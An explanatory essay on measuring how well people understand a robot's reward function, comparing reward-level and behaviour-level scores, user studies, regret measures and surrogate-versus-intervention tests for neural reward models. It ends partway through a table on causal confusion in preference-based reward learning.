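A researcher can't ask a person about every state. Brown and colleagues show that without further assumptions, no finite number of observed actions can prove that a policy is exactly aligned, because a policy that acts at random might get them all right by luck. They therefore assume that the policy is optimal for some reward function. For people, the equivalent assumption is that all of someone's predictions follow from one belief about the reward, so each answer is also evidence about situations the researcher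 didn't ask about.

### The weights that fit a behaviour

Under this assumption, a scorer can work out before the test which beliefs lead to the right behaviour. In *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2019) call the set of weights under which a policy is optimal the policy's *behavioural equivalence class*. Brown and colleagues call it the *consistent reward set*.

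On the map where the delivery robot takes two extra steps to avoid a patch of mud, the scorer counts the features on each route and subtracts one route's counts from the other's.

| | Mud | Recharge | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Direct route | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Difference | −1 | 0 | 2 |

The detour is optimal only if its return is at least as high as the direct route's, so the weights have to satisfy

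w · (−1, 0, 2) ≥ 0

Multiplying this out gives −w(mud) + 2w(step) ≥ 0, or w(mud) ≤ 2w(step), which means that crossing mud is at least as bad for the robot as taking two steps. If a step has a weight of −1, mud must have a weight of −2 or lower.

Each possible belief is a point in a space with one dimension per weight. The beliefs that satisfy the inequality lie on one side of a flat boundary, in a region called a *half-space*. When the robot walks through mud because the detour would add four steps, the difference between its route and the detour is (1, 0, −4), which gives w(mud) ≥ 4w(step). Both inequalities hold only in the overlap, or *intersection*, of the two half-spaces, where mud is between two and four times as bad as a step. The recharge weight can be anything, because neither map has a charging station.

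The general rule has one inequality for each state s, each optimal action a and each alternative action b:

w · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0

Here μ(s, a) is the expected discounted total of each feature the robot collects if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. A whole policy gives inequalities for every state, but a demonstration gives them only for the states it passes through, so it usually rules out fewer weights. In one of Brown and Niekum's examples, a robot on a small grid avoids a grey square, but the demonstration is still consistent with grey and white squares having the same weight. A demonstration that starts from a different corner rules this out and narrows the weights as much as the whole policy does.

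The scorer can now mark a belief using only multiplication, without working out what the person would expect on each map. Ana's weights of −6 for mud and −2 for steps satisfy both of the delivery robot's inequalities. A mud weight of −5 with a step weight of −1 satisfies the inequality from the two-step detour but not the one from the four-step detour.

Ties can make this key much stricter than it looks. Crossing two patches of mud lowers the delivery robot's reward by the same amount as adding six steps. If the scorer counts both routes as correct and requires the person's weights to make both optimal, then w(mud) has to be exactly 3w(step), and a person who puts the mud penalty at 2.99 times the step penalty fails. Brown and Niekum describe the same problem in an earlier teaching algorithm, which wrongly counted the teaching as complete once it had shown two tied actions.

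### The belief that fits everything

A belief that sets every weight to zero, meaning that the robot has no preferences, also passes this key. It fits any behaviour because the left side of every inequality is zero, which satisfies "≥ 0". Lee and colleagues exclude this belief by requiring the weight vector to have length 1.

The inequality also admits beliefs on the boundary. A person who thinks a patch of mud is exactly as bad as two steps would consider the detour and the muddy route equally good on the first map, although the robot would never take the muddy route there. Brown and Niekum state that any weights in the set lead to no loss of return unless they make the reward the same everywhere, but this seems to overlook the boundary. They assume that a policy chooses evenly between tied actions, so this person would expect the muddy route half the time, for an average loss of 0.5. These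 sets are also not strictly equivalence classes, since a belief on the boundary belongs to more than one of them.

Brown and colleagues close the gap with the *aligned reward set*. Let OPT(R) be the set of all policies that are optimal under R. A reward function R′ is in the aligned reward set of R if

OPT(R′) ⊆ OPT(R)

which means that every policy that is optimal under R′ is also optimal under R. The zero reward fails because it makes every policy optimal, including terrible ones. The boundary belief fails because it makes the muddy route optimal.

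For rewards made of weighted features, they offer a quick check that replaces ≥ with > and compares every optimal action with every non-optimal one. Any belief that passes is in the aligned reward set, but some beliefs in the set fail. Suppose the robot has two equally good routes, A and B, and a worse one, C. A person who ranks them A, C, B correctly expects the robot to take A, but fails the check because they put C above B. A scorer who can compute the best behaviour under the person's belief should instead test directly whether all of that behaviour is also optimal under the robot's reward.

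### Expecting what might happen, or being ready for it

The inclusion can run in either direction. If H is the reward function the person believes the robot has, OPT(H) ⊆ OPT(R) means that everything the person expects is something the robot might do, while OPT(R) ⊆ OPT(H) means that everything the robot might do is something the person expects. The two conditions differ on the map where the robot is indifferent between crossing two patches of mud and taking six extra steps.

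| Belief | Routes the person expects | Might the robot take all of them? | Do they include all the robot's options? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mud penalty of 3 | Mud or detour | Yes | Yes |
| Mud penalty of 4 | Detour | Yes | No |
| Robot doesn't care about anything | Any route at all | No | Yes |

The person who believes in a penalty of 4 passes Brown and colleagues' version but might stand in the mud, confident that the robot will go round it. A score meant to keep people out of the robot's way should therefore test the second inclusion, but not that one alone, because a person who thinks the robot might do anything will always pass it and still not know where to wait for a package. Requiring both inclusions means that the two rewards have exactly the same optimal policies, which is the equivalence that optimality-preserving transformations define. If the robot has only one optimal policy, the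 first inclusion already guarantees the second.

*Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) uses a cautious definition of a misspecified reward. A person gives the robot a reward function and expects certain results, such as that the robot will never enter a certain area. The reward is misspecified if even one of the robot's optimal policies violates an expectation. These expectations concern how often the robot visits certain states, so a person can be right about what matters to them without predicting the whole route.

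A single drawn route can't test the second inclusion, because it shows only one of the behaviours a person expects. The researcher would also have to show other routes and ask whether the robot might take them.

### How the choice of maps changed the result

The 2022 study by Lee and colleagues compared two ways of choosing demonstrations, both meant to rule out as many candidate weights as possible. The baseline method compares the robot's route with routes that depart from it by a single action. The counterfactual method compares it with the routes a person would probably expect, given the demonstrations already seen. Half the participants with each method also got gradual teaching, which introduced the features a few at a time.

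The participants were in four groups of 54 people. Each participant learned about three robots from five to seven demonstrations each and then predicted each robot's path on six new maps, two easy, two medium and two hard. The researchers disguised mud and other features as coloured shapes so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew about mud.

A map counted as hard if few plausible weightings led to the correct path, where any weighting with the right signs counted as plausible. If every mud penalty from 1 to 6 is equally plausible for the delivery robot, 80 percent of them lead to the correct path on a map with a single two-step detour. A harder map has three routes: one crosses two patches of mud, another crosses one patch and adds two steps, and the last is dry but adds six steps. The robot takes the second route, and only penalties between 2 and 4, or 40 percent of the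 plausible ones, lead to that choice.

Which teaching method scored better depended on the difficulty of the test maps. On the easy maps, 90 percent of paths were optimal among people taught by the baseline method, against 83 percent for the counterfactual method. On the hard maps, the counterfactual method led by 44 percent to 37. Across all the maps, the difference between the methods was not significant (p = 0.49).

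The results for the four groups suggest a more specific explanation.

| Teaching method | Easy maps | Hard maps | All maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 91% | 39% | 67% |
| Baseline, gradual | 88% | 35% | 66% |
| Counterfactual | 75% | 42% | 63% |
| Counterfactual, gradual | 91% | 45% | 68% |

The counterfactual method did badly on easy maps only when it introduced all the features at once. Lee and colleagues (2024) suggest that the demonstrations may have moved too quickly past the early ideas, which would fit this pattern. The gradual version did at least as well as every other group on both kinds of map, but the overall differences between groups were not significant.

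### Right about the reward, wrong about the robot

The route a person predicts depends on their belief about the reward and on two other factors that Mechergui and Sreedharan separate from it: the person's picture of the environment and of what the robot can do in it, and the way the person plans. An error in either factor can produce a wrong prediction even when the belief about the reward is correct.

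*Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* warns that someone may understand every feature and weight but be unable to turn them into an optimal plan. A researcher who has also asked the person what they think the weights are can easily check for this by computing the best route under those weights. If the computed route is right but the route the person drew is wrong, the problem is planning.

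Lee and colleagues point out that no reward function for the delivery robot would make it go round a patch of mud and then walk through it later in the same delivery. If a person draws a route like this, they have planned badly, and there is little point in looking for the weights behind it. It may also help to score each step separately. The regret formula for fragments also works for a single step, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write it that way. Without discounting, the regrets of the steps add up to the regret of the whole route. A loss where the robot must choose between mud and a detour suggests a wrong weight, while a loss from stepping back and forth on dry ground is more likely to be carelessness.

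Mistakes about the environment are harder to spot. In Mechergui and Sreedharan's example, a robot can press one of two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, and its supervisor has mixed them up. Even if the supervisor knows that the robot's reward favours the safe state, they will predict the wrong switch. A scorer who worked backwards from this prediction would conclude that the supervisor thinks the reward favours the unsafe state.

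The same confusion can arise with the delivery robot. Someone might have all its weights right but think it needs three steps to cross a muddy square, when it needs only one. This person expects crossing to reduce the reward by 3 + 2 = 5, and so expects the robot to add four steps to avoid it. Someone who knows how fast the robot is but thinks the mud penalty is 5 will draw the same route. The two people need different corrections, but we can't distinguish them using maps with mud and detours like this one, however many we use.

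One solution is to ask people directly how the robot moves, for example how many steps it needs to cross mud. The scorer can then compute what the robot's own reward would recommend if the person's answer were true, and compare the person's prediction with that. By this standard, the person who is wrong about the robot's speed is still right about its reward. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) gives some reason to think that beliefs about the reward can be separated from beliefs about how the robot moves. It considers two people who want a robot to reach the same goal, one of whom wrongly believes it can pass through walls. A learner can still recover the reward they share from their choices between parts of routes.

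Correcting for false beliefs about the environment makes sense if the study is about the reward. If the question is whether someone can work safely next to the robot, their prediction should be compared with what would really happen.

### What the reward recommends and what the robot does

So far, the robot has always taken the route with the highest learned reward. Real robots often don't, because it is hard to train a policy to maximise a reward. Suppose the delivery robot rarely met two-step detours during training and now walks straight through the mud on those maps, even though going round would earn more under its learned reward. Someone who knows the reward exactly will wrongly predict the detour, while someone who has only noticed the robot's habit will correctly predict that it walks through the mud.

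A study that scores beliefs about the learned reward should use the optimal behaviour under that reward as the ground truth. Otherwise, people lose points for not knowing about flaws in the training. Testing whether people can anticipate the robot has to use the trained policy's actual behaviour, since that is what they will encounter. A study can score the same answers both ways, and should at least report how much the two ground truths differ. If each test map has a single best route and the policy takes it on only 90 percent of maps, someone with a perfect reward belief and perfect planning can expect to score at most 90 percent against the policy.

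Flawed policies also produce misleading demonstrations. People who watch the robot wade through mud it should have avoided will reasonably conclude that its mud penalty is small. This belief is wrong when scored against the learned reward, but the demonstrations caused the error. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem because their grids were small enough for them to compute the optimal behaviour, and they showed people only that.

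For a robot arm or a car, researchers may be unable to compute the optimal behaviour and have to use the best policy they can train instead. A person may then predict a route with a higher return under the learned reward than the robot's own, so the answer has negative regret. Marking it wrong would make no sense in a test of reward beliefs, because the person has found a better way to maximise the robot's reward than the robot has.

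## How much does the measured accuracy depend on the level chosen?

The same person can rank first at one level and last at another. The table shows the scores at each level for the four people who watched the delivery robot, assuming the robot doesn't discount later rewards.

| Level and score | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward: length of the error | 4.72 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
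| Reward: cosine | 1 | 0.986 | 0.988 | 0.978 |
| Reward: feature overlap, signed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Preferences: 17 pairs of routes | 100% | 94% | 76% | 100% |
| Behaviour: two maps | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Behaviour: three maps | 100% | 67% | 67% | 100% |

The length of the error is the square root of the squared error, so that is the only row where lower is better. The two maps each have one patch of mud and a dry detour, which adds two steps on one map and four on the other. The third map has three patches of mud and a detour that adds eight steps.

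Ana comes last on error length but gets perfect scores on everything else. Dev comes last on the cosine and on overlap, yet predicts every route correctly. Ben beats Carla by 50 points on two maps, but his lead disappears when the third map is included. All these differences come from the scoring, since each person's beliefs are the same in every row and every prediction in the table is the best route under that person's weights, which rules out planning mistakes.

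### Ana and Dev: faults in the formulas

Ana's error of 4.72 equals the length of the robot's weight vector because she doubled every weight. If she had tripled them, her error would be 9.43 and she would still predict every route correctly. Dev's overlap is low because his extra feature adds four items to a set of six. The four are the feature itself and its comparisons with the other three features.

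EPIC and STARC remove both problems, so these low scores are no evidence that knowing a reward and predicting behaviour are different skills.

A better distance doesn't settle whether Ben or Carla is more accurate. Carla's error is larger than Ben's, but her cosine is slightly better, with her weight vector 8.9 degrees from the robot's and Ben's 9.5 degrees. She overestimates the mud penalty, which makes her vector longer (5.48 against Ben's 4.20), and a shift of a given size turns a long vector through a smaller angle than a short one. EPIC also put Carla slightly ahead in the world with two squares, but Ben does better on the 17 pairs and on the two maps.

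### Ben and Carla: the choice of maps

The robot goes round the mud if the detour adds fewer than three steps per patch. Ben puts this limit at 2.1 steps and Carla puts it at 4.1. Each gets a map wrong only if the extra steps per patch on that map fall between their limit and the robot's.

| Test | Extra steps per patch | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| One patch, two or four extra steps | 2 and 4 | 100% | 50% |
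| Three patches, eight extra steps | 2.67 | 0% | 100% |
| All three maps | 2, 2.67 and 4 | 67% | 67% |
| 17 pairs of routes | from 0.67 to 12 | 94% | 76% |
| Many maps, spread evenly | from 1 to 6 | 82% | 78% |

Detours on a square grid add an even number of steps. A map with a single patch can therefore have a ratio of 2, 4 or 6, but nothing between 2.1 and 3, so no such map can reveal Ben's mistake. Carla's limit is just above 4, one of the possible ratios. If her mud penalty were 3.9 instead of 4.1, she would get full marks on the first two maps.

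Scores on the evenly spread maps come closest to matching the errors in the weights. Ben's limit is off by 0.9 and Carla's by 1.1, so over a range of 5, Ben gets 18 percent of the maps wrong and Carla gets 22 percent. On the three maps, their lost return is the same, because each loses 1 on the map they get wrong.

Features that never appear on the maps don't affect scores based on maps or routes. Suppose someone has the weights for mud and steps right but thinks the robot doesn't care about recharging. Their error has a length of 3.5, their cosine is 0.67 and their overlap is 0.5, all far worse than Carla's. They still get every map and every pair of routes right, because no map has a charging station.

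### When the level itself matters

On a map with only two routes, asking which one the robot rates higher is the same as asking which one it will take. The gap between Ben's 94 percent on pairs and his 100 percent on two maps therefore comes entirely from the choice of maps. The preference and behaviour levels can differ only when a map has at least three routes.

Suppose a map has a muddy five-step route and two dry detours, of seven and nine steps. The returns of the three routes, in that order, are −8, −7 and −9 under the robot's reward function, and −9.1, −7 and −9 under Carla's belief about it. She correctly expects the robot to take the seven-step detour, so she scores 100 percent on behaviour. But she wrongly ranks the nine-step detour above the muddy route, so she orders only two of the three pairs of routes correctly.

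Someone can also get nearly every pair right and still predict the wrong route. Ten routes make 45 pairs, and only nine include the best route. A person who swaps the best two routes but orders the rest correctly gets 44 pairs right, or 98 percent, but predicts the second-best route instead of the best.

A perfect score for ranking all the routes guarantees a perfect score for identifying the best one, but not the reverse. Once people make mistakes, a higher score at one level doesn't guarantee a higher score at another.

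### Random weights in place of people

Wilde and Alonso-Mora tested how closely the cosine between estimated and true weights tracks similarity in behaviour. They used three planning problems: a car-like robot moving among people, a simulated car on a road, and a robot arm serving drinks. They drew 100 random lists of weights, took one as the true weights, and treated all 100 as estimates of it. They computed the best path under each estimate.

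Their score for behaviour is the *relative reward*, which is the reward of the path the person expects divided by the reward of the best path, both under the true weights. They invert the fraction if the rewards are negative, so a person who expects the delivery robot to take a route with a return of −8 when the best has −7 would score 7/8.

Repeating this for 40 random draws gave 1,000 combinations of true weights and planning task for each problem. The table shows the average correlations.

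| Problem | Features | Cosine and relative reward | Relative reward on one task and on another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-like robot | 3 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Driving | 4 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Serving drinks | 8 | 0.45 | 0.80 |

Results varied widely around the averages. In the driving problem, the correlation between cosine and relative reward ranged from −0.39 to 0.96. For some true weights, estimates with a cosine of about 0.95 led to paths near the bottom of the reward range, while for others, almost any estimate with a cosine above 0.5 led to a nearly perfect path.

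For the car-like robot and the driving problem, behaviour scores from two different tasks agreed with each other barely more than a behaviour score agreed with the cosine. Changing the task therefore affected the result about as much as changing the level. This is less true of driving if only the order of the estimates matters, since the rank correlation was 0.76 between tasks and 0.56 between cosine and relative reward. Serving drinks was the exception, because an estimate that did well on one task usually did well on the others.

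Wilde and Alonso-Mora attribute the weak link with the cosine to how planners respond to weights. A small change in the weights often leaves the best path unchanged, and then a slightly larger change sends the robot round the other side of an obstacle. When the detour adds four steps, Carla's error in the weights is large enough to change the best path.

They also give a small example in which two estimates swap ranks, as Ben and Carla do. A robot's reward gives weights of 0.5 each to a short path and a smooth one. One estimate has weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the other 0.6 and 0.4, and both have a cosine of 0.98 with the robot's weights. On the way to one destination, the first estimate loses 0.08 and the second 0.52. On the way to another, the first loses 0.17 and the second loses nothing.

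### Does this apply to people's beliefs?

In these simulations a robot estimates a user's weights, but the calculations would give the same results if a person were estimating the robot's weights. The theorem that a cosine below 1 puts no limit on the lost reward therefore applies to people's estimates too. So does a second theorem, that a high relative reward on one task doesn't guarantee a relative reward above 0 on another.

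Ordinary mistakes may be much less damaging than the second theorem suggests. On maps with only mud and steps, Ben's relative reward is always at least 0.70 and Carla's at least 0.73, however long the route. But someone who overlooks mud altogether would expect the robot to wade through any number of patches to save two steps, so their relative reward can get as close to 0 as the map allows.

The correlations are harder to apply to people, because people's beliefs aren't random lists of weights. All the simulated weights were positive, so no estimate had a sign wrong. A person who thinks the robot likes mud would probably do badly on both scores, and a few such people could raise the correlation. But after good teaching, most people should be close to the truth, and correlations tend to be lower when everyone is similar. Mistakes in drawing routes would probably lower the correlation further.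 A study with human participants could easily find a correlation well above or below 0.45.

### Small average errors and large losses

Scoring a belief by its average error over a sample of situations has a related weakness. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove that a low enough expected error guarantees low regret even in the worst case. But they also prove that for any fixed level of error, some realistic data distributions allow an *error-regret mismatch*, in which a reward function is nearly right on test data but leads to bad behaviour.

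The main cause is that maximising a reward changes which situations come up. Suppose someone thinks the delivery robot gets 20 for recharging instead of 3.5. If one in a thousand test moves reaches a charger, their average error is 16.5/1,000 = 0.0165 per move. Ben is off by 0.9 each time the robot crosses mud. If one in ten moves crosses mud, his average error is 0.09, more than five times as large.

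If a charger is four steps off the robot's route, a visit adds eight steps. The robot would lose 8 to gain 3.5, so it ignores the charger. The person who overestimates the value of recharging expects the robot to go, which would mean a net loss of 4.5. Chargers are rare in the test data, but a robot with that reward would look for them.

Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems persist with policy regularisation, a common training method that discourages large departures from a reference policy. People may be partly protected from these problems because they probably don't search through a robot's options as thoroughly as a training algorithm does. Someone can hold a badly mistaken belief about chargers but not think of it while drawing a route, so their prediction would be better than their belief. A STARC distance, which limits regret across all policies in its environment, would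 still register the mistake.

### The same people, scored twice

*Validating metrics for reward alignment in human-autonomy teaming* (Sanneman and Shah, 2023) examines how such scores relate to each other in people. It reports the factor analysis of four metrics from Sanneman's thesis, which found one component for features and weights (*feature alignment*) and one for policies (*policy alignment*). Factor analysis is a method for finding a few hidden quantities that could explain which scores rise and fall together. A score's *loading* measures how strongly it is tied to one of those quantities.

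The policy metrics had weaker loadings than the feature metrics. In *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023) suggest that this is because people find it hard to turn a reward function into an optimal policy.

With only four metrics, the two components average two metrics each, so a component could reflect a shared type of question as easily as a shared type of understanding. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* had also divided its assessments into feature and policy assessments before any data were collected, so the result matches the way the tests were designed.

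Sanneman and colleagues then used one metric of each kind to see whether better explanations led to better scores. In one experiment, each square of a five-by-five grid had a reward between −1 and 1. Heat maps explained the rewards by merging the squares into one to eight regions. Some maps grouped squares by similar reward, and others by something irrelevant, such as column. The researchers measured how bad an explanation was by its *distortion*, the average squared error when predicting a square's reward from its region.

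Participants ranked features by importance and drew the best path they could find. The ranking score is the overlap between the person's pairwise comparisons and the correct ones. The path score is

score = 1 − (best return − return of the person's path) / (best return − worst return)

In a second experiment, the reward depended on how blue a colour was. The heat map covered a colour chart, and participants then planned a path through a separate grid to collect coloured samples. Each experiment had 45 participants after exclusions. The table shows the rank correlations between distortion and the two scores. These correlations should be negative if worse explanations lead to worse understanding.

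| Experiment | Reward function | Feature ranking | Best path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Changes gradually | −0.97 | −0.63 |
| Grid | Random | −0.83 | −0.68 |
| Colours | Changes gradually | −0.47 | Weak, not significant |
| Colours | Changes in jumps | −0.40 | Weak, not significant |

In the colour experiment, a researcher who had only the rankings would conclude that better explanations helped, while one who had only the paths would find no clear effect. Sanneman and colleagues give two likely reasons. Some participants found the best path by luck, even when their explanation contained no information. The colour experiment also had the extra step of applying what people had learned from the colour chart to the grid.

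The path results are inconclusive. When Sanneman and colleagues combined both colour rewards in one model, the path score fell by 1.11 for each unit of distortion, and the ranking score fell by 0.70. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but there is no sign that distortion affected the path score less. The path score was too noisy for the effect to be significant (p = 0.12).

The scores also differ a lot in size. For an undistorted explanation, the models fitted to the grid data predict a ranking score of 0.35 and a path score of 1.02, just above the maximum of 1. A reversed comparison counts twice against the ranking score, because it removes one item from the intersection and adds one to the union, so someone with half the comparisons right scores only a third. The path score sets its zero at the worst possible path, so a mediocre path can easily score well. The two scores therefore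 can't be read as the shares of the reward and the behaviour that people understood.

It is less clear whether the choice of level would change which type of explanation looks best. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* compared many types using a suite of assessments. Telling people about the reward directly worked well whether the reward had few features or many. Abstractions, which group related features, came next and also reduced workload when the reward was complex. These headline results rank the explanations across all the assessments combined, so they don't show whether direct information is best for both features and behaviour. The colour experiment suggests that researchers should check this, since two explanations that differ clearly on one score may be indistinguishable on the other.

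### Two kinds of understanding, or one measured badly?

The two components might reflect separate kinds of understanding, one of the robot's reward function and one of what it will do. Or people might have a single belief about the reward function that the behaviour tests measure poorly.

Knowing the reward weights and predicting the robot's behavior are probably separate skills. Some people know the weights but plan badly, and others, like a few participants in the study of algorithms, predict well without knowing the reward. Better scoring would not make these people's scores for the two skills agree.

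But weak agreement between scores doesn't prove that they measure separate skills. The simulations by Wilde and Alonso-Mora used only one belief per estimate and a planner instead of a fallible person, yet the average correlation between cosine and relative reward was still no higher than 0.45. A factor analysis of such data might well find two components even though only one kind of understanding was involved.

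Part of the problem is that a single map is a poor sample of behaviour. A standard correction from psychology estimates how strongly two measures would correlate if one of them were free of this noise. It divides their correlation by the square root of the noisy measure's agreement with itself, which here is the correlation between tasks. This gives 0.41/√0.44 ≈ 0.62 for the car-like robot, 0.65 for driving and 0.50 for serving drinks. These estimates are rough because they use averages over very different cases, but they suggest that testing on many maps would close only part of the gap.

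The cosine itself probably accounts for much of the rest, because it ignores how much each feature varies on the maps and which features occur together. EPIC and STARC followed regret much more closely in small random environments. Those experiments used different tasks and a different measure of regret, so the comparison is only suggestive, but reward and behaviour seem to agree much better when the reward score accounts for equivalent rewards and the environment.

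On this evidence, poor measurement seems the better explanation for most of the disagreement between levels, although people surely do differ in planning ability. A study could separate the two explanations by comparing the routes people draw on many maps with the best routes under the weights they state. If the routes usually match, both answers come from the same belief. If they don't, and the same person answers consistently on similar maps, that person is using something other than the stated weights to predict the robot.

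## What is the correct answer when the reward is a neural network without named features?

Suppose someone watches a kitchen robot for a week and concludes that it cares about keeping away from people. If its reward function were like the delivery robot's, a researcher could check this by looking up the weight on distance to a person. But the kitchen robot's reward function is a neural network that takes in a camera image and returns a number, and no part of it is labeled "distance to a person". The researcher therefore has to decide what would make the statement true before marking it right or wrong.

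### Fitting a model with named features

One option is to fit a *surrogate*, a simple model in human terms that imitates the network. The researcher records the network's reward at many moments, measures features that a person could name at the same moments, and uses regression to find the weights that best reproduce the rewards:

reward ≈ b₀ + b₁ × (near a person) + b₂ × (near the stove) + …

By this standard, the statement is true if b₁ is clearly below zero. The researcher can also ask people for all the weights and compare them with the fitted ones, as with a linear reward. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (Jenner and Gleave, 2022) describes earlier work by Russell and Santos, who fitted a simple model to a learned reward to estimate each feature's importance.

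In language models, a reward model scores texts instead of robot behaviour. To study one such model, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, had GPT-4 Turbo label 160,800 pairs of conversations for 19 features, such as harmlessness and eloquence. They then regressed the reward model's scores on these labels, with a separate baseline for each prompt, and called each fitted weight a *feature imprint*. After the reward model was trained on this dataset, the imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, and that of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. A harmless text therefore scored about 2 points higher after training than a harmful one with the same other labels, on a scale that ran from −8.5 to 6.2.

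These weights are only as good as the labels. Revel and colleagues found that some labels changed when a different language model assigned them. For the kitchen robot, a researcher would have to decide what counts as "near" and whether a hand reaching into the picture counts as a person.

A surrogate also leaves some of the network's reward unexplained. The usual measure of how much it captures is

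R² = 1 − (variance of the surrogate's errors) / (variance of the network's rewards)

If R² is 0.6, no weighted sum of the chosen features can have a correlation above √0.6 ≈ 0.77 with the network's rewards on those moments. Someone could match every fitted weight and still be unable to predict much of what the network rewards. Scoring against the surrogate can also penalise people for correct beliefs about features it leaves out. If the robot avoids shiny surfaces and shininess isn't on the list, a person who has noticed this gets no credit. A study that uses a surrogate should therefore report R² next to people's scores.

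### When people always stand at the stove

The weights can be wrong even when R² is high. Suppose that every person the robot came near during training was standing at the stove. The teacher wanted the robot to keep its distance from people, and the network learned to give −3 when the robot was near both a person and the stove and 0 when it was near neither. The training data didn't determine how to divide the −3 between the two, and this network happens to give −4 for being near the stove and +1 for being near a person.

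| Where the robot is | Network's reward | Training moments | Later moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near a person at the stove | −3 | 50 | 45 |
| Near a person elsewhere | +1 | 0 | 5 |
| Near the stove, with nobody there | −4 | 0 | 5 |
| Near neither | 0 | 50 | 45 |

A surrogate whose only feature is "near a person" fits the training moments perfectly (R² = 1), with a weight of −3. The statement is true under this surrogate.

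The other way to test the statement is to change only the feature in question and see what happens to the reward:

effect = average of [R(same moment, near a person) − R(same moment, not near a person)]

Putting a person next to the robot raises the reward by 1, whether or not the robot is at the stove. By this standard, the statement is backwards, because the network rewards being near people.

The surrogate improves only slowly as the data become more varied. In the later moments, where the robot is sometimes near a person or the stove but not both, the average reward is −2.6 near a person and −0.4 otherwise. The surrogate's weight is the difference, −2.2, which still has the wrong sign, although the drop in R² to 0.46 is a warning. If the robot were near only the person in one of the 100 moments and near only the stove in another, R² would be 0.87 and the weight −2.84. The sign would be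 right only if the robot were near just one of them in more than three out of eight moments.

With "near the stove" added to the surrogate, regression on the later moments finds the exact weights of +1 and −4. The training moments don't determine the weights, because any two that add up to −3 fit equally well. Revel and colleagues guard against this by dropping a feature if the others predict more than 80 percent of its variation. In the kitchen's training data, both features meet that criterion, and whichever one the researcher keeps gets the full weight of −3.

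Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, make the same distinction for language models. In their example, negative texts in a dataset tend to have more typos. Comparing the average rewards of positive and negative texts may then show a large effect of sentiment even if the reward model responds only to typos. They recommend measuring how the reward changes when only the attribute being studied, here sentiment, is changed.

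The surrogate's weight still correctly summarizes how the reward varied across the recorded moments, but "cares about" seems to mean more than that. A cook who steps away from the stove and expects the robot to keep its distance is relying on the effect of a person's position, so intervention is the better standard for this statement.

### Learned robot rewards that pick the wrong feature

The kitchen example is invented, but robots do learn rewards like this. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained reward functions for a simulated arm that had to pick up the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube was always red and the smaller one blue. The researchers then swapped the colours. A reward function given object positions and similar data ranked 98 percent of pairs correctly before the swap but only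 54 percent after it. One given images fell from 83 to 17 percent, which means it usually preferred the smaller cube after the swap.

Someone who had watched this robot in training might say "It wants the larger cube." That belief would count as correct if it were scored against a surrogate whose only feature is size. But swapping the cubes' colours shows that the image-based reward depends mostly on colour.

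More varied training and better feedback can reduce the confusion. When Hwang and colleagues trained the image-based reward on four tasks at once, with the larger cube red in two tasks and blue in the other two, accuracy on the swapped picking task rose to 53 percent. When they also supplied the reason for each preference ("the cube is larger") and trained the reward to rely on it, accuracy reached 96 percent. For that reward, a surrogate and an intervention should mostly give the same answer about size.

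*CIVIL* (2025) studies the same confusion in robots that imitate people directly. A robot that should attend to a cup may instead infer the cup's position from a nearby bowl. This doesn't affect its performance as long as the bowl stays in the same position relative to the cup, so good performance doesn't show that the robot uses the feature a person would name.

### What exactly to change

"Keeping away from people" doesn't specify how far the researcher should move the person. If the network penalises only distances under one metre, moving someone from three metres away to two doesn't change the reward, while moving them from 1.5 metres to 0.5 changes it a lot. The researcher has to choose the distances before running the test, preferably ones that will occur where people meet the robot.

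An average effect can also hide opposite effects in different situations. The network might penalise being near a person when the robot holds a knife but reward it when the robot is handing over a cup. If both situations were equally common and the effects equally strong, the average would be zero, and the belief that the robot doesn't care about people would count as correct. Reporting the effect separately for different situations avoids this. Reber and colleagues distinguish the average effect in cases that already have the attribute from the average effect in cases that lack it, and find that the two can differ substantially.

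In a simulator, a researcher can move a person and leave everything else alone. Doing this in a real photograph requires editing, which may also change the lighting or remove a shadow. Reber and colleagues had a similar problem with text: when they asked a language model to make a review more negative, it also corrected typos. They therefore rewrote each text twice, first to change the attribute and then to change it back. They compared the two rewrites and ignored the original, so the typo corrections cancelled out. This works if the side effects are the same in both directions and their effect on the reward doesn't depend on the attribute. An image researcher could try the same method by editing a person out of a picture and then putting one back, though changes in lighting may be harder to cancel out than typo corrections.

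Looking inside the network doesn't replace this kind of test. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents software for examining reward models made from language models. Such a model's score is a weighted sum of contributions from the network's parts, so it is easy to calculate how much each part adds. Nadaf also swapped each part's activity between a preferred answer and a rejected one and measured how much the score changed. The two measurements ranked the parts differently, with an average rank correlation of −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other. A part that appears to add a lot to the score may therefore have little effect when someone changes it, perhaps because other parts compensate.

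### Situations the network never saw

The kitchen intervention separates the person from the stove by using combinations that never occurred in training. The network returned +1 for a person away from the stove, but a second network trained on the same data from a different random starting point might return −3. Both would fit the training data perfectly but give opposite answers about people.

*Causal confusion*, in which a learner mistakes a feature that merely accompanies the goal for the goal itself, can persist even with a lot of training data. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained rewards for three simulated robot tasks on more than 50,000 comparisons each. They checked each reward on new pairs of behaviours, then used it to train a robot and compared the result with a robot trained on the true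 reward.

| Task | New pairs ranked correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching for a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
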